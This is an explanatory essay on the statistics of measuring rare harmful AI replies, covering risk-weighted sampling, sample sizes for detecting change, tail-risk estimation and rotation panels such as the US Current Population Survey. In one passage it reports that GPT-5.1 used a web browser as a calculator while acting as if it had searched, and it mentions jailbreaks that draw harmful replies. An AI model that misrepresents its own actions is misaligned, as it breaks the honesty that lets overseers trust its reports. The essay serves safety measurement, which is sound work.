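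A language model then labels each sampled item as violating or not, with errors that are a separate problem. If p is an item's chance on a single draw and y is 1 when the item violates the policy, the estimated prevalence is

Σ (Cy/p) / Σ (C/p), with both sums over the sample.

This estimator divides a Hansen-Hurwitz estimate of violating views by a Hansen-Hurwitz estimate of all views. When ν is 1, the views cancel out of C/p, so the estimate is the weighted share of sampled items that are violating, with weights proportional to 1/(s^γ + ε).

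Pinterest's dashboards also show an *effective sample size*, which measures how uneven the weights are. It is (Σa)²/Σa², where a = C/p for each sampled item. If all the weights are equal, it is the number of labels. If nine of ten labels have a weight of 1 and the tenth has a weight of 91, the effective sample size is only 1.2, because the tenth label has 91% of the total weight.

### What the scores gained

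Over a year of production, adding the score to the weights raised the share of violating items in the sample by factors of 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 in three policy areas. Dobi and colleagues say this reduces the number of labels needed for a given precision. It probably does, but we can't tell by how much from these factors, because a score can multiply the number of positives without improving the estimate.

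Their simulation measures precision directly. They created an artificial population of 300,000 items, 0.5% of them violating, drew 10,000 labels, and repeated this 500 times for each value of γ.

| γ | Width of 95% interval, relative to γ = 1 | Effective sample size as a share of labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | about 1.85 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| 2 | about 0.85 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 2.9 | about 0.01 |

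Raising γ from 0 to 1 narrowed the interval by about 46%. Achieving the same reduction at γ = 0 would take roughly 3.4 times as many labels. At γ = 4 the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1, even though a fifth of the sampled replies were violations, because a few extreme weights dominated every estimate. The estimates at γ = 4 were also 7.5% too high on average, which the team attributes to the ratio becoming unstable when the effective sample size is very small.

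The effective sample size fell by more than half between γ = 0 and γ = 1, even though the estimate became much more precise. This happens because effective sample size doesn't depend on which items have the large weights. When violations are rare, a large weight can make the estimate very imprecise if it falls on a violating item, but it has little effect on a harmless one. A low effective sample size is therefore a useful warning of unstable weights, but it can badly understate the precision of a well-designed sample.

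The square-root rule corresponds to γ = ½ when scores are calibrated probabilities, but the simulated scores were not calibrated, and the simulation did best with γ between 1 and 2. Under the distributions that Dobi and colleagues specify, the odds that an item is violating rise with the 4.5th power of s/(1 − s), so the square root of the risk rises with about the 2.25th power. This made γ = 1 gentler than the ideal and γ = 4 far too steep. The right γ depends on the classifier, so an AI company could not simply copy Pinterest's. The team advises trying γ = 0 and γ = 1 for a few days, then using the smallest value that finds enough positives while keeping the effective sample size above a target.

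Pinterest also tested the effect of a worse classifier by replacing the scores with less informative ones, keeping γ at 1 and the true labels unchanged. Moderate degradation widened the interval by 27% and severe degradation by 63%, while the bias stayed within 0.3% of the true rate. This is what design-based theory predicts. The interval widened because positives fell from 1.9% to 0.8% of the sample. The effective sample size hardly changed, so Pinterest also tracks the number of positives.

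The estimated interval can also be too narrow when there are few positives, as in the million-reply example. Liu reports that YouTube got better results from the *stratified Wilson interval*, which adjusts for small counts in each group.

### The same design for AI replies

A private reply normally has one reader, so C is 1 and the weight becomes s^γ + ε. For a bot that posts in public channels, C would be the number of readers. The classifier has to score every reply in the frame. The estimate is again a weighted share of the graded replies.

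Pinterest can label an item once and apply that label to all of its views, even if there are a million, so sampling items by views makes each label cover more views. A chat service has to grade private replies one at a time, so only the risk score can make its sampling more efficient.

Pinterest stores each sampled item's views by country, section of the app and age of the content, and computes prevalence for any of these from the same sample. An AI company could do the same by language, product or model version, but the estimates would be less precise for small groups. If a language accounts for 2% of replies and its risk scores are typical, about 2% of the graded replies will be in that language, and its estimated rate of harm will have roughly seven times the relative error of the overall rate.

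Late grades can also bias the estimated rate of harm if the company treats the graded replies as the whole sample. A safety team will naturally want to review the highest-scoring replies first, so the replies still ungraded when the weekly report is due will mostly have low scores. Liu recommends *post-stratification*, in which the company estimates the harmful share within each band of scores, then weights each band by its known share of all traffic. This removes the bias as long as the ungraded replies in a band are as likely to be harmful as the graded ones.

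Once each band has an estimated rate, those rates can be applied to traffic that nobody has graded. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest does this for about 100 product experiments a day. In roughly 300 checks, the 95% interval from this shortcut contained the estimate from direct labelling 92% of the time. In an experiment that filtered out high-scoring items from two categories, direct labelling found that prevalence fell by 19.4% and 23.5%, while the shortcut gave 27.0% and 36.0%. Chance could account for the gap, but the method does assume that items with the same score are equally likely to be harmful in both arms of an experiment. That assumption is risky when the two arms are an old and a new AI model. If the new model fails in a way that the classifier has never seen, its harmful replies will get low scores and the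 calculation will show no increase.

### How many grades it takes to detect a change

Estimating the rate of harmful replies is much easier than detecting a change in it. Liu's rule of thumb is that keeping the error to 20% or less requires about 100 positive labels. If 100 in every 100,000 replies are harmful, finding that many with a simple random sample would require grading about 100,000 replies.

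To detect a change, the company has to choose how often it will accept a false alarm and how often it wants to catch a real change. A common choice is a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed and an 80% chance of detecting a change of the stated size, which is the test's *power*. If the rate goes from p₁ to p₂ and the two samples are independent, the number of replies to grade in each period is approximately

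n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For a rise from 100 to 120 per 100,000, the bracket is 0.0022 and the squared difference is 0.00000004, so about 431,000 replies must be graded per period.

| Rate per 100,000, before and after | Replies to grade in each period |
| --- | --- |
| 100 to 200 | 23,500 |
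| 100 to 150 | 78,400 |
| 100 to 120 | 431,000 |
| 10 to 12 | 4.3 million |
| 1 to 1.2 | 43 million |

A company grading 5,000 random replies a week would find about five harmful ones at the starting rate. The rate would have to rise nearly fourfold for the company to have an 80% chance of noticing the increase.

These rates are realistic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the full paper on OpenAI's replay study by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, gives measured rates for successive versions of ChatGPT. Disallowed sexual content rose from 88.7 to 110.2 per 100,000 replies between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Detecting a change of that size takes about 337,000 grades per model. Disallowed self-harm content fell from 5.0 to 3.7 per 100,000, which looks like a similar proportional change, but detecting it would take about 4 million grades per model. Language models did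 all the grading in the study, which makes hundreds of thousands of grades affordable, but not tens of millions.

Choosing replies by risk score reduces the number that must be graded. The size of the reduction depends mostly on how much harm the classifier misses. Suppose the classifier flags 1% of traffic, the company splits its grading between flagged and unflagged replies in the best proportion, and harm rises by the same factor in both groups.

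| Share of harmful replies that the classifier flags | Grades per period to detect 100 to 120 |
| --- | --- |
| No classifier | 431,000 |
| 60% | 214,000 |
| 80% | 121,000 |
| 95% | 43,000 |

The first improvement in the table halves the number of replies that must be graded, and the last cuts it by nearly two thirds. Planning on the bottom row would be unwise, though, because the classifier is likely to miss a new kind of harm. Keeping some of the same units in both periods can reduce the number further when their results are correlated over time.

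Pinterest reports much better sensitivity. Dobi and colleagues give typical *minimum detectable effects*, the smallest changes the system would detect with 80% power, of 6.0% in an area with 50,000 labels a day, 6.5% in one with 100,000 and 5.0% in one with 10,000. These are relative changes between two seven-day windows, so the smallest budget amounts to 70,000 labels per window. The area with the fewest labels has the best sensitivity because the areas differ in prevalence and in the quality of their scores. Pinterest keeps the prevalence confidential, but under simple random sampling, 70,000 labels per window could detect a 5% change only if about 8% of views were violating. If 100 per 100,000 were violating, detecting that change would take 6.4 million labels per window. The Pinterest figures are therefore a poor guide to what an AI company could detect for a rare harm.

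They are also best cases, as the team acknowledges, because the formula treats each day's error as independent. If the errors for every pair of days in a week had a correlation of 0.2, the variance of the weekly average would be 2.2 times as large. At Pinterest, day-to-day movement often comes less from sampling error than from ambiguous labels and shifts in topic, and more labels alone can't fix either. The team checks the formula against past variation in its series.

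### Noticing a behaviour that nobody was tracking

Discovering that a behaviour exists takes far fewer replies than measuring a change in its rate. If a behaviour has rate p, the chance that n random replies contain no example is about exp(−np), which is 5% when np is 3. This gives the "rule of three", which says that when a sample of n contains no cases, the upper 95% limit on the rate is about 3/n. *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study of an AI system for mental health support, used this rule to put an upper limit on how often the system's safeguards missed people at risk. Clinicians reviewed a random sample of 600 conversations. If a sample of that size contains no misses, the limit is 0.5%, or 500 per 100,000, which is weak assurance for such a serious failure.

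*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) applies the same reasoning to a sample of about 100,000 conversations, where a behaviour with a true rate of 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once. But one example among 100,000 is easy to overlook. Williams and colleagues set a stricter standard when they searched GPT-5.4's traffic for new kinds of misbehaviour. They assumed that their automated audit would notice any behaviour that appeared at least 10 times, and allowed for up to ten new behaviours. They limited each behaviour's chance of appearing fewer than 10 times to 0.5%, which kept the total chance of missing any of them to at most 5%.

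With about 700,000 sampled replies, the threshold is 2.86 per 100,000. A behaviour at that rate would appear 20 times in the sample on average, and fewer than 10 times only 0.5% of the time. The audit found nothing new, so the researchers concluded that no new behaviour exceeded the threshold. This assumes that the audit never misses a behaviour with at least 10 examples. Their only evidence for this is one fairly common behaviour, which the audit would have caught before release. GPT-5.1 used a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched.

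Williams and colleagues sampled user turns uniformly. They suggest that future work could reach rarer failures by skewing the sample and correcting for the skew.

### Harms too rare to appear in a sample

Another approach is to generate new replies instead of searching the log for harmful ones. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a safe reply thousands of times and then a harmful one. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five small open models with safety training. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each request once with its most likely wording. When it answered each request 10,000 times with normal randomness, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of them.

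Generating 10,000 replies per prompt is expensive, so the team used *importance sampling*. They made a less safe version of each model, which produces harmful replies more often, and sampled from that proxy. They then weighted each reply by the ratio

(probability that the real model writes this reply) / (probability that the proxy writes it).

Suppose the real model gives a particular harmful reply once in 10,000 attempts and the proxy gives it once in 10. Each time the proxy gives the reply, it counts as 0.0001/0.1 = 0.001 of a harmful reply. In 500 attempts the proxy will give it about 50 times, for a total of 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the correct rate of 1 in 10,000. If the 500 attempts came from the real model instead, there would be a 95% chance of seeing no harmful reply.

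This is the same idea as Horvitz-Thompson weighting, with possible replies in place of logged ones. The proxy must likewise have some chance of producing every harmful reply that the real model could produce, or the estimate will miss some of the risk. As with a risk score, a proxy that is too different from the real model gives a few replies enormous weights. Angell and colleagues reduced this problem by blending the proxy with the original model and tuning the blend. Their estimates generally agreed with brute-force sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and 500 replies were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The method needs access to the model's weights, and any mistakes by the automated judge carry through to the estimate.

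It estimates the risk for a given prompt. The rate in traffic is the average of that risk over all the prompts people send, and neither the 313 chosen requests nor other hard test prompts can provide that average. One prompt's risk also can't be assumed to apply to similar prompts. When the team had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the target, the probability of a harmful reply often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Qwen2.5-7B, it rose from 1 in 5,000 to 45% under the worst rewording.

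Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, avoid the proxy by generating many replies in parallel from the real model. At intervals they copy the unfinished replies that seem likely to become harmful, drop some of the others, and adjust the weights to keep the estimate unbiased. The same replies can be reused if the definition of harm changes, whereas a proxy built for one definition may fail under another. But this method also works on only one prompt at a time. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, cover a whole distribution of prompts, but the distribution is artificial, and they say their probabilities should be read "not as estimates of deployment prevalence".

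A company could use prompt-level risks to estimate harm across its traffic by sampling prompts from its own log with known inclusion probabilities πᵢ. If r̂ᵢ is an unbiased estimate of the risk for prompt i, then Σ r̂ᵢ/πᵢ over the sampled prompts is an unbiased estimate of the expected number of harmful replies if the model answered the whole log again. This differs from the number of harmful replies that users actually received, but it may be more useful for very rare harms, since the actual number in any one week could easily be zero. Angell and colleagues leave estimating frequencies over ordinary prompts to future work. They tested only single-turn requests, and long conversations would also require a model of how the user responds to each reply.

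## How rotation panels measure change

Detecting a rise from 100 to 120 per 100,000 takes 431,000 grades per period if the two samples are independent. Measuring some of the same units in both periods often reduces the number needed. A logged reply belongs to a single week, so a panel of AI traffic would have to follow something that lasts longer, such as an account. Statisticians developed the theory for farms, businesses and households, which can be measured in more than one period.

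*Rotation Designs and Composite Estimation in Sample Surveys*, by Patrick Cantwell of the US Census Bureau, describes a rotation design as a compromise between drawing a fresh sample every period and keeping the same units throughout. With fresh samples, the difference between two estimates partly reflects which units happened to be in each sample. Keeping the same units removes most of this noise, but the same people have to answer repeatedly, some stop answering, and nobody who joined the population after the sample was drawn is included.

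### The variance of a change

Suppose the sampler measures n units in each of two periods, choosing them at random from a much larger population. Let σ² be the variance of the values, the same in both periods, and let P be the overlap. Let ρ be the correlation between a unit's values in the two periods. ρ is 1 if every unit keeps its position relative to the others, and 0 if a unit's value in one period doesn't help predict its value in the next.

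For any two sample means ȳ₁ and ȳ₂,

Var(ȳ₂ − ȳ₁) = Var(ȳ₁) + Var(ȳ₂) − 2 Cov(ȳ₁, ȳ₂).

Each variance is σ²/n. Each mean is a sum of n values divided by n, so the covariance is 1/n² times the sum of the covariances between every value in the first sample and every value in the second. Two different units contribute practically nothing. The nP shared units contribute ρσ² each, which makes the covariance Pρσ²/n. The variance of the change is therefore

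(2σ²/n)(1 − Pρ).

With an overlap P of 0.75 and a correlation ρ of 0.8, the bracket is 0.4, so the variance is 40% of what two fresh samples would give. Fresh samples would need 2.5 times as many units for the same precision. If the 431,000 grades had been for units that could stay in the sample, about 172,000 per period would have been enough at that overlap and correlation. With ρ at 0.1, the number would fall only to about 399,000.

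So the result depends almost entirely on ρ, the correlation between a unit's values in consecutive periods. For a yes-or-no value with a steady rate p, a unit that is "yes" in one period has a probability of p + ρ(1 − p) of being "yes" in the next. If 4% of people are unemployed and ρ is 0.49, an unemployed person has about a 51% chance of being unemployed a month later. When p is tiny, this probability is almost equal to ρ. For a harm that affects one unit in a thousand, a correlation of 0.8 would mean that about four in five affected units were affected again in the next period, which seems unlikely.

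Overlap makes averages over time less precise, because a sample that is too high in one period tends to be too high in the next, so the errors cancel less. The average of the two means has variance (σ²/2n)(1 + Pρ), which is 1.6 times the variance with fresh samples when P is 0.75 and ρ is 0.8. A company that wanted one harmful-output rate for a whole year would get a more precise estimate by drawing new units every week.

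### Why the current level favours less overlap

It isn't obvious that last period's data can say anything about the current level, but they can. Suppose the whole sample averaged 50 last period and the units that stayed averaged 52. They were 2 too high compared with the best estimate available at the time, and if ρ is 0.8 they are probably still about 1.6 too high. If they average 55 now, a corrected estimate of the current level is 53.4. In general, the corrected estimate is

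(shared units now) + ρ × (whole sample last period − shared units last period).

Its variance is (σ²/n)[(1 − ρ²)/P + ρ²]. The part with 1 − ρ² comes from movement that last period's values don't predict, averaged over only nP units. The other part is the error of last period's whole sample. The new units give a separate estimate of the current level, with variance σ²/(n(1 − P)). Weighting the two estimates in inverse proportion to their variances gives a combined variance of

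(σ²/n) × [1 − (1 − P)ρ²] / [1 − (1 − P)²ρ²].

With no overlap or complete overlap, this is just σ²/n, so the old data add nothing. With no overlap, there are no shared units to correct. With complete overlap, the shared units are last period's whole sample, and the correction is zero. The gain comes from the units that have left, whose old values show whether the remaining ones were unusual. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best overlap for the level:

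P = √(1 − ρ²) / (1 + √(1 − ρ²)).

The square root is never more than 1, so the best overlap is never more than half. At ρ = 0.8 the best overlap is 0.6/1.6, or 37.5%, and the variance is 80% of σ²/n. At ρ = 0.5 the best overlap is 46%, and the variance is only about 7% below σ²/n.

Raymond Jessen studied partly matched samples in a 1942 bulletin on farm surveys. Patterson (1950) developed the theory for longer series in *Sampling on Successive Occasions with Partial Replacement of Units*, and William Cochran's textbook *Sampling Techniques* gives the formula for the best share of units to keep from one sample to the next.

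The table compares the three goals at ρ = 0.8. Each figure is a variance, given as a percentage of the variance with no overlap. The level column uses the best combination of old and new data, and the other columns use plain sample means.

| Overlap | Change between periods | Current level | Average of both periods |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 37.5% | 70% | 80% | 130% |
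| 50% | 60% | 81% | 140% |
| 75% | 40% | 88% | 160% |
| 100% | 20% | 100% | 180% |

The values in the level column change fairly little with overlap, so a sampler who cares mainly about change can use 75% overlap and still keep more than half of the possible gain for the level, but estimates of averages become less precise.

### Four months in, eight months out, four months in

The Current Population Survey provides the official US unemployment rate. The Census Bureau conducts it every month for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, using a sample of about 60,000 eligible households. A household is in the sample for four consecutive months, out for eight, and in for another four before leaving permanently. It gives up to eight interviews over 16 months.

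Each month one group of households begins this cycle and another finishes it. The sample has eight groups of about equal size, one at each interview from first to eighth. Six of them, all but those at their first and fifth interviews, were also in the sample a month earlier, so the monthly overlap is 75%. The four groups at their fifth to eighth interviews were in the sample in the same month of the previous year, so the yearly overlap is 50%.

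The eight-month break is there for the yearly comparison, and it also spreads out the burden on each household. The Canadian and Australian labour-force surveys, as Cantwell describes them, keep households in without a break and then drop them:

| Survey | Pattern | Overlap with previous month | Overlap with same month a year earlier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 4 in, 8 out, 4 in | 75% | 50% |
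| Canada | 6 in, then out | 83% | none |
| Australia | 8 in, then out | 88% | none |

The US survey had a less regular schedule before July 1953. A new group entered in each of five consecutive months, no group entered in the sixth, and each group stayed for six months. Cantwell (1988) points out in *Variance Formulae for the Generalized Composite Estimator Under A Balanced One-Level Rotation* that the mix of new and old groups therefore changed from month to month, and so did the variance formula. When each month has one group at each stage of its stay, the same formula always applies.

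Each household starts with the usual Horvitz-Thompson weight. Statisticians then adjust the weights to account for households that did not respond and to match independent counts of the population by age, sex, race and ethnicity. The Census Bureau's *Current Population Survey* (2019), the survey's technical manual, still calls the weighted total a Horvitz-Thompson estimator, although the adjustments make it somewhat different from the pure form.

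Each of the eight groups is meant to be a small sample of the whole country. If the weights of the unemployed people in one group add up to 950,000, multiplying by eight gives that group's estimate of national unemployment, 7.6 million. The groups give eight estimates of the same quantity every month, and the variance formula applies with groups in place of units. The monthly change in the unweighted average of the eight estimates has variance (2σ²/8)(1 − 0.75ρ), where σ² is now the variance of one group's national estimate and ρ is the correlation between a group's estimates in successive months. This formula is a special case of Cantwell's general result. The formula assumes that different groups are uncorrelated.

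Both assumptions can be checked against data. *Optimizing the Current Population Survey Composite Estimator* (McIllece, 2022) computed the correlations from January 2003 to June 2022. Estimates from different sets of households had correlations close to zero. Estimates from the same households one month apart had an average correlation of about 0.80 for the number of employed people and 0.49 for the number of unemployed people. Twelve months apart, the averages were about 0.25 and 0.08.

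With these correlations, the overlap should reduce the variance of a monthly change in employment to 40% of what it would be with fresh samples, and in unemployment to 63%. For a yearly change, the figures are 88% and 96%. The overlap helps less for unemployment because people move in and out of it quickly.

### From a plain average to a composite estimate

Overlap already reduces the variance of the plain difference between two months, but the plain difference weights all groups equally. Continuing groups are much better evidence of change than new ones because they have a value for both months, so a sampler could give them more weight when estimating change. In an example from Cantwell, each month has two groups, one of them shared with the previous month, and ρ is 0.8. The plain difference has 60% of the variance it would have with a fresh sample each month. Giving the shared group five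 sixths of the weight reduces this to 33%.

This estimate of change does not equal the difference between the two plain estimates of the level, so an agency that published all three would be releasing inconsistent figures. Cantwell notes that government data releases usually have to be consistent. The agency could use the unequal weights for the levels too, but the variance of the level estimates would then be 44% higher than with equal weights.

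A *composite estimator* gets much of the gain while keeping the figures consistent. In its basic form, with a single coefficient K, it is

(1 − K) × (this month's plain estimate) + K × (last month's composite + change in the continuing groups).

The composite estimate of the current level is a weighted average of two estimates. The first uses only this month's data. The second adds the change measured in the continuing groups to last month's published composite. K is the weight on the second estimate, so when K is 0 the composite uses only this month's data. Last month's composite already includes information from earlier months, so the statistician needs only that figure and two months of group data. In Cantwell's example, a composite that uses two months of group data, plus the last data from the group that left before those months, reduces the variance of change to 41% of the fresh-sample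 value and the variance of the level by 18%.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics has used a version with a second coefficient, A, in its current form since 1998. Let xₜᵢ be the weighted total in month t for the group at its i-th interview. The *AK composite estimator* is

Ŷₜ = (1 − K)Sₜ + K(Ŷₜ₋₁ + Δₜ) + Aβₜ.

Its terms are as follows, with invented figures for unemployment in millions:

| Term | Meaning | Calculation | Value |
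| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sₜ | Plain estimate, the sum of all eight xₜᵢ | 2.05 + 5.55 | 7.60 |
| Ŷₜ₋₁ | Last month's composite | | 7.20 |
| Δₜ | Change in the six continuing groups, scaled up to eight | 4/3 × (5.55 − 5.40) | 0.20 |
| βₜ | Groups at interviews 1 and 5, minus a third of the other six | 2.05 − 5.55/3 | 0.20 |

In this example, the two incoming groups total 2.05 million and the six continuing groups total 5.55 million, up from 5.40 million last month. The factor of 4/3, or 8/6, scales the six continuing groups up to the full sample of eight. In βₜ, dividing the continuing total by three makes it comparable with the total for the two incoming groups.

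For unemployment, K is 0.4 and A is 0.3, so the composite is 0.6 × 7.60 + 0.4 × (7.20 + 0.20) + 0.3 × 0.20 = 7.58 million. The plain estimate was 7.60 million, and adding the estimated change to last month's figure gave 7.40 million. The last term added 0.06 million because the incoming groups showed more unemployment than the continuing ones.

The A term restores most of the influence that incoming groups lose through K. A plain estimate gives each group's data for this month a weight of 1. With K at 0.4 and no A term, each incoming group has a weight of 0.6 and each continuing group about 1.13. Setting A to 0.3 changes these weights to 0.9 and about 1.03. According to the Census Bureau, the term is meant to reduce both the variance and the bias linked to how long households have been in the sample.

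For employment, K is 0.7 and A is 0.4, which gives incoming groups a weight of 0.7 and continuing groups 1.1. A larger K makes sense because employment is more stable, so last month's data are a better guide. McIllece recounts that Lent, Miller and Cantwell found both pairs of values in 1994 by searching a grid for a reasonable compromise between monthly levels, monthly changes and annual averages. The coefficients were still in use in 2022.

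### What makes the composite unbiased

The composite, unlike the plain estimate, relies on every group giving an unbiased estimate of the true total at every stage. If this holds and Yₜ is the true total in month t, each xₜᵢ has expected value Yₜ/8.

- The plain estimate Sₜ has expected value Yₜ.
- The change term Δₜ has expected value 4/3 × 6/8 × (Yₜ − Yₜ₋₁), which is Yₜ − Yₜ₋₁.
- The term βₜ has expected value 2Yₜ/8 − (1/3)(6Yₜ/8), which is zero.

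If last month's composite was unbiased, this month's has expected value (1 − K)Yₜ + K(Yₜ₋₁ + Yₜ − Yₜ₋₁), which is Yₜ. An error in the starting value fades because it is multiplied by K each month. After four months, about 3% of it remains when K is 0.4, and 24% when K is 0.7.

The plain estimate is right as long as the errors in the eight groups average to zero. The composite weights the groups unequally, so the same errors no longer cancel, and the recursion carries part of them into later estimates. In practice, people's answers vary with the number of interviews they have given, and McIllece finds that this makes the composite slightly lower than the plain estimate.

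Estimating change without bias requires weaker conditions than estimating the level without bias. Cantwell proves that if each stage's bias stays the same from month to month, the composite level is off by a constant amount, which disappears when one month is subtracted from the next. A level that is consistently 1% too low can still give a reliable trend. But the biases must stay fixed, and the continuing groups must represent the whole population in both months, including anyone who has just joined it.

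McIllece compared the composite with the plain weighted estimate, which already benefits from the 75% overlap. The composite reduced the standard error of the monthly change by an average of 16.2% for employment, but by only 2.9% for unemployment. McIllece calls the composite's value for unemployment questionable, given the bias it adds.

Multiplying the savings together shows that most of the added precision comes from interviewing the same households again, and much less from the composite formula. For unemployment, overlap alone should reduce the standard error of a monthly change to about 80% of what it would be with a fresh sample each month, and adding the composite reduces it to about 77%. For employment, the figures are about 63% and 53%. A new panel with a correlation of 0.5 or less would lose little by starting with the plain estimate.

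### The missing survey of October 2025

A federal government shutdown from 1 October to 12 November 2025 stopped all work on the survey. Interviewers collected no data for October, even after the shutdown ended, so November's estimates lacked the previous month's figures, which the composite normally builds on. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Current Population Survey* explains how the agency handled the gap and measures its effect on the estimates.

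The bureau kept the rotation on schedule, as if the October interviews had taken place. The last available sample was September's, and only half of November's groups had been in it:

| Scheduled interview in November | Position in September |
| --- | --- |
| 1st | not yet in the sample |
| 2nd | not yet in the sample |
| 3rd | 1st interview |
| 4th | 2nd interview |
| 5th | on the eight-month break |
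| 6th | on the eight-month break |
| 7th | 5th interview |
| 8th | 6th interview |

The overlap therefore fell from 75% to 50%. For the November composite, the bureau replaced the usual one-month change term with the change from September to November in the four shared groups, and otherwise followed its normal method.

The gap also made interviewing harder. A quarter of the households were taking part for the first time, twice the usual share, and another quarter were returning after a long break. First interviews take longer and usually require a visit, while most later ones are by telephone. The bureau extended collection to 30 November, but the response rate still fell to a record low of 64.0%, from an average of 68.4% over the previous 12 months.

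Each month the bureau publishes the smallest change in the unemployment rate that counts as statistically significant at the 90% confidence level. In September it was 0.21 percentage points, and in November it was 0.26. Three separate causes multiplied the standard error:

| Cause | Factor |
| --- | --- |
| Lower response rate | 1.04 |
| Change in the weighting | 1.06 |
| Comparison over two months instead of one | 1.12 |
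| All three together | 1.23 |

Only the factor of 1.06 measures how much the composite lost from its weaker link to the past. The factor for response is about what a smaller sample would produce, since √(68.4/64.0) is 1.03.

The largest factor would apply to a two-month comparison in any year, because fewer households are shared over two months and those that are have had more time to change. The variance formula predicts its size quite well. In McIllece's data, the correlation for unemployment is about 0.49 after one month and 0.37 after two, so the bracket 1 − Pρ rises from 1 − 0.75 × 0.49 = 0.63 to 1 − 0.5 × 0.37 = 0.81. The square root of the ratio is 1.13, close to the bureau's 1.12, even though the formula ignores the composite.

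The unemployment rate rose from 4.4% in September to 4.6% in November, according to Alaska Business. That rise of 0.2 points was below the new threshold, and the bureau's news release, *The Employment Situation* (2025), described the rate as "little changed from September". On the rounded figures, the rise would also have been just below the usual threshold of 0.21.

A weekly panel of AI traffic could lose a period in the same way, for instance through a logging failure, and the rotation pattern would affect how much damage that did. If the US survey had used Canada's pattern of six months in a row, two thirds of the November sample would also have been in the September sample, or three quarters with Australia's eight months. The damage to the US survey was brief, as the bureau returned to its usual method in December and November's weighting change had a negligible effect on December's standard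 error.

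## What can be kept in a panel of AI interactions

An AI system gives each reply once, and grading the same text again a month later would only show whether the grader had changed. A panel can instead keep accounts, which usually come back with more requests, or conversation openings, meaning everything up to and including the user's latest message. The company can give an opening to another model and collect a new reply. A panel of accounts works much like a panel of households, but it measures trends in rare harms poorly. Openings are better suited to measuring the effect of a new model.

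### Sampling accounts, then replies

An account panel needs two draws. The company first draws accounts, with probability πₐ for account a, and keeps them on a rotation schedule. Each week it then draws replies from the log of every account in the panel, with probability qᵢ for reply i. A reply enters the sample only if both draws select it, so its inclusion probability is πₐqᵢ and its Horvitz-Thompson weight is

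1/(πₐqᵢ).

The estimate is design-unbiased by the same proof as before, even though replies from one account tend to enter the sample together.

Suppose every account has a 1 in 1,000 chance of selection and the company grades up to 20 replies per account each week. For an account that received 20 replies, qᵢ is 1 and each graded reply has a weight of 1,000. For an account that received 400, qᵢ is 1/20 and the weight is 20,000, so a single harmful reply in the heavier user's sample can change the estimate substantially. A standard remedy is to select accounts with probability proportional to their number of replies. If the account with 20 replies has a 1 in 10,000 chance of selection and the account with 400 has a 1 in 500 chance, grading 20 replies from each gives every graded reply a weight of 10,000.

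A panel can't keep this balance for long. An account's πₐ stays fixed while the account is in the panel, but people's use of a chat service varies widely from week to week. If the light user receives 200 replies the following week, qᵢ falls to 1/10 and the weight rises to 100,000. The estimate is still unbiased as long as the company uses that week's qᵢ, but the weights become more uneven the longer the panel runs.

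For the per-account rate, the weight is 1/πₐ, but the grading is harder because the company has to know whether an account received any harmful reply. If one of the heavy user's 400 replies was harmful, grading 20 of them has only a 1 in 20 chance of finding it. Counting only the accounts where a graded reply was harmful would make the estimate far too low, so the company would have to grade every reply in the sampled accounts or rely on a classifier for most of them.

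### Why following accounts adds little precision

Most companies will want the trend in the per-reply rate. Whether an account panel helps depends on how similar the replies within an account are. Suppose the panel has m accounts in each period, the company grades b replies from each, so that n = mb, and every reply has the same weight. Let σ² be the variance of a reply's value and c the correlation between two replies to the same account. Assume a stable account effect, meaning that c is the same whether the two replies come from the same period or different ones.

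The mean of one account's b replies has variance (σ²/b)[1 + (b − 1)c], because each reply is correlated with the b − 1 others. Averaging over m accounts gives a variance for each period of

(σ²/n)[1 + (b − 1)c].

Now let P be the share of accounts that stay for the second period. There are mP of these, and each contributes b² pairs of replies, one from each period, with covariance cσ². Dividing the total by n² gives a covariance between the two period means of (σ²/n)bPc. The variance of the change is the sum of the two variances minus twice this covariance:

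(2σ²/n)(1 + c[b(1 − P) − 1]).

Two independent random samples of n replies would give a variance of 2σ²/n, so the factor in round brackets is the panel's variance divided by theirs. With b = 20, c = 0.05 and P = 0.75, it is 1 + 0.05 × (5 − 1) = 1.2, so the panel is less precise than drawing fresh replies from the whole log each time. To match the 431,000 random replies per period that would detect a rise from 100 to 120 per 100,000, the panel would need about 517,000 grades, from almost 26,000 accounts.

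The table gives the same factor for other designs, with c at 0.05:

| Graded replies per account | No overlap | 75% overlap | Complete overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 1.15 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 1.95 | 1.20 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 5.95 | 2.20 | 0.95 |

The panel is better only when b(1 − P) is below 1. This requires grading fewer than four replies per account at 75% overlap, or keeping more than 95% of the accounts at 20 replies per account. Even then, the gain can't exceed c, which is 5% here.

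For a rare harm, a correlation of 0.05 means that when an account has received one harmful reply, another reply to it has about a 5% chance of being harmful too, far above the overall rate. The earlier example of ten people with a jailbreak has almost exactly this correlation. If each person received 100 replies, six of which were harmful, then for any one harmful reply, five of that person's other 99 replies were also harmful.

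That example also shows how the assumption of a stable account effect can fail. Once the company blocks the jailbreak, an account's harmful replies in the first week no longer help predict its harmful replies in the second. If d is the correlation between replies to the same account in different periods, the factor becomes 1 + (b − 1)c − bPd. With d at zero, the factor is 1.95 at any overlap, so keeping the same accounts recovers none of the precision lost by clustering the sample.

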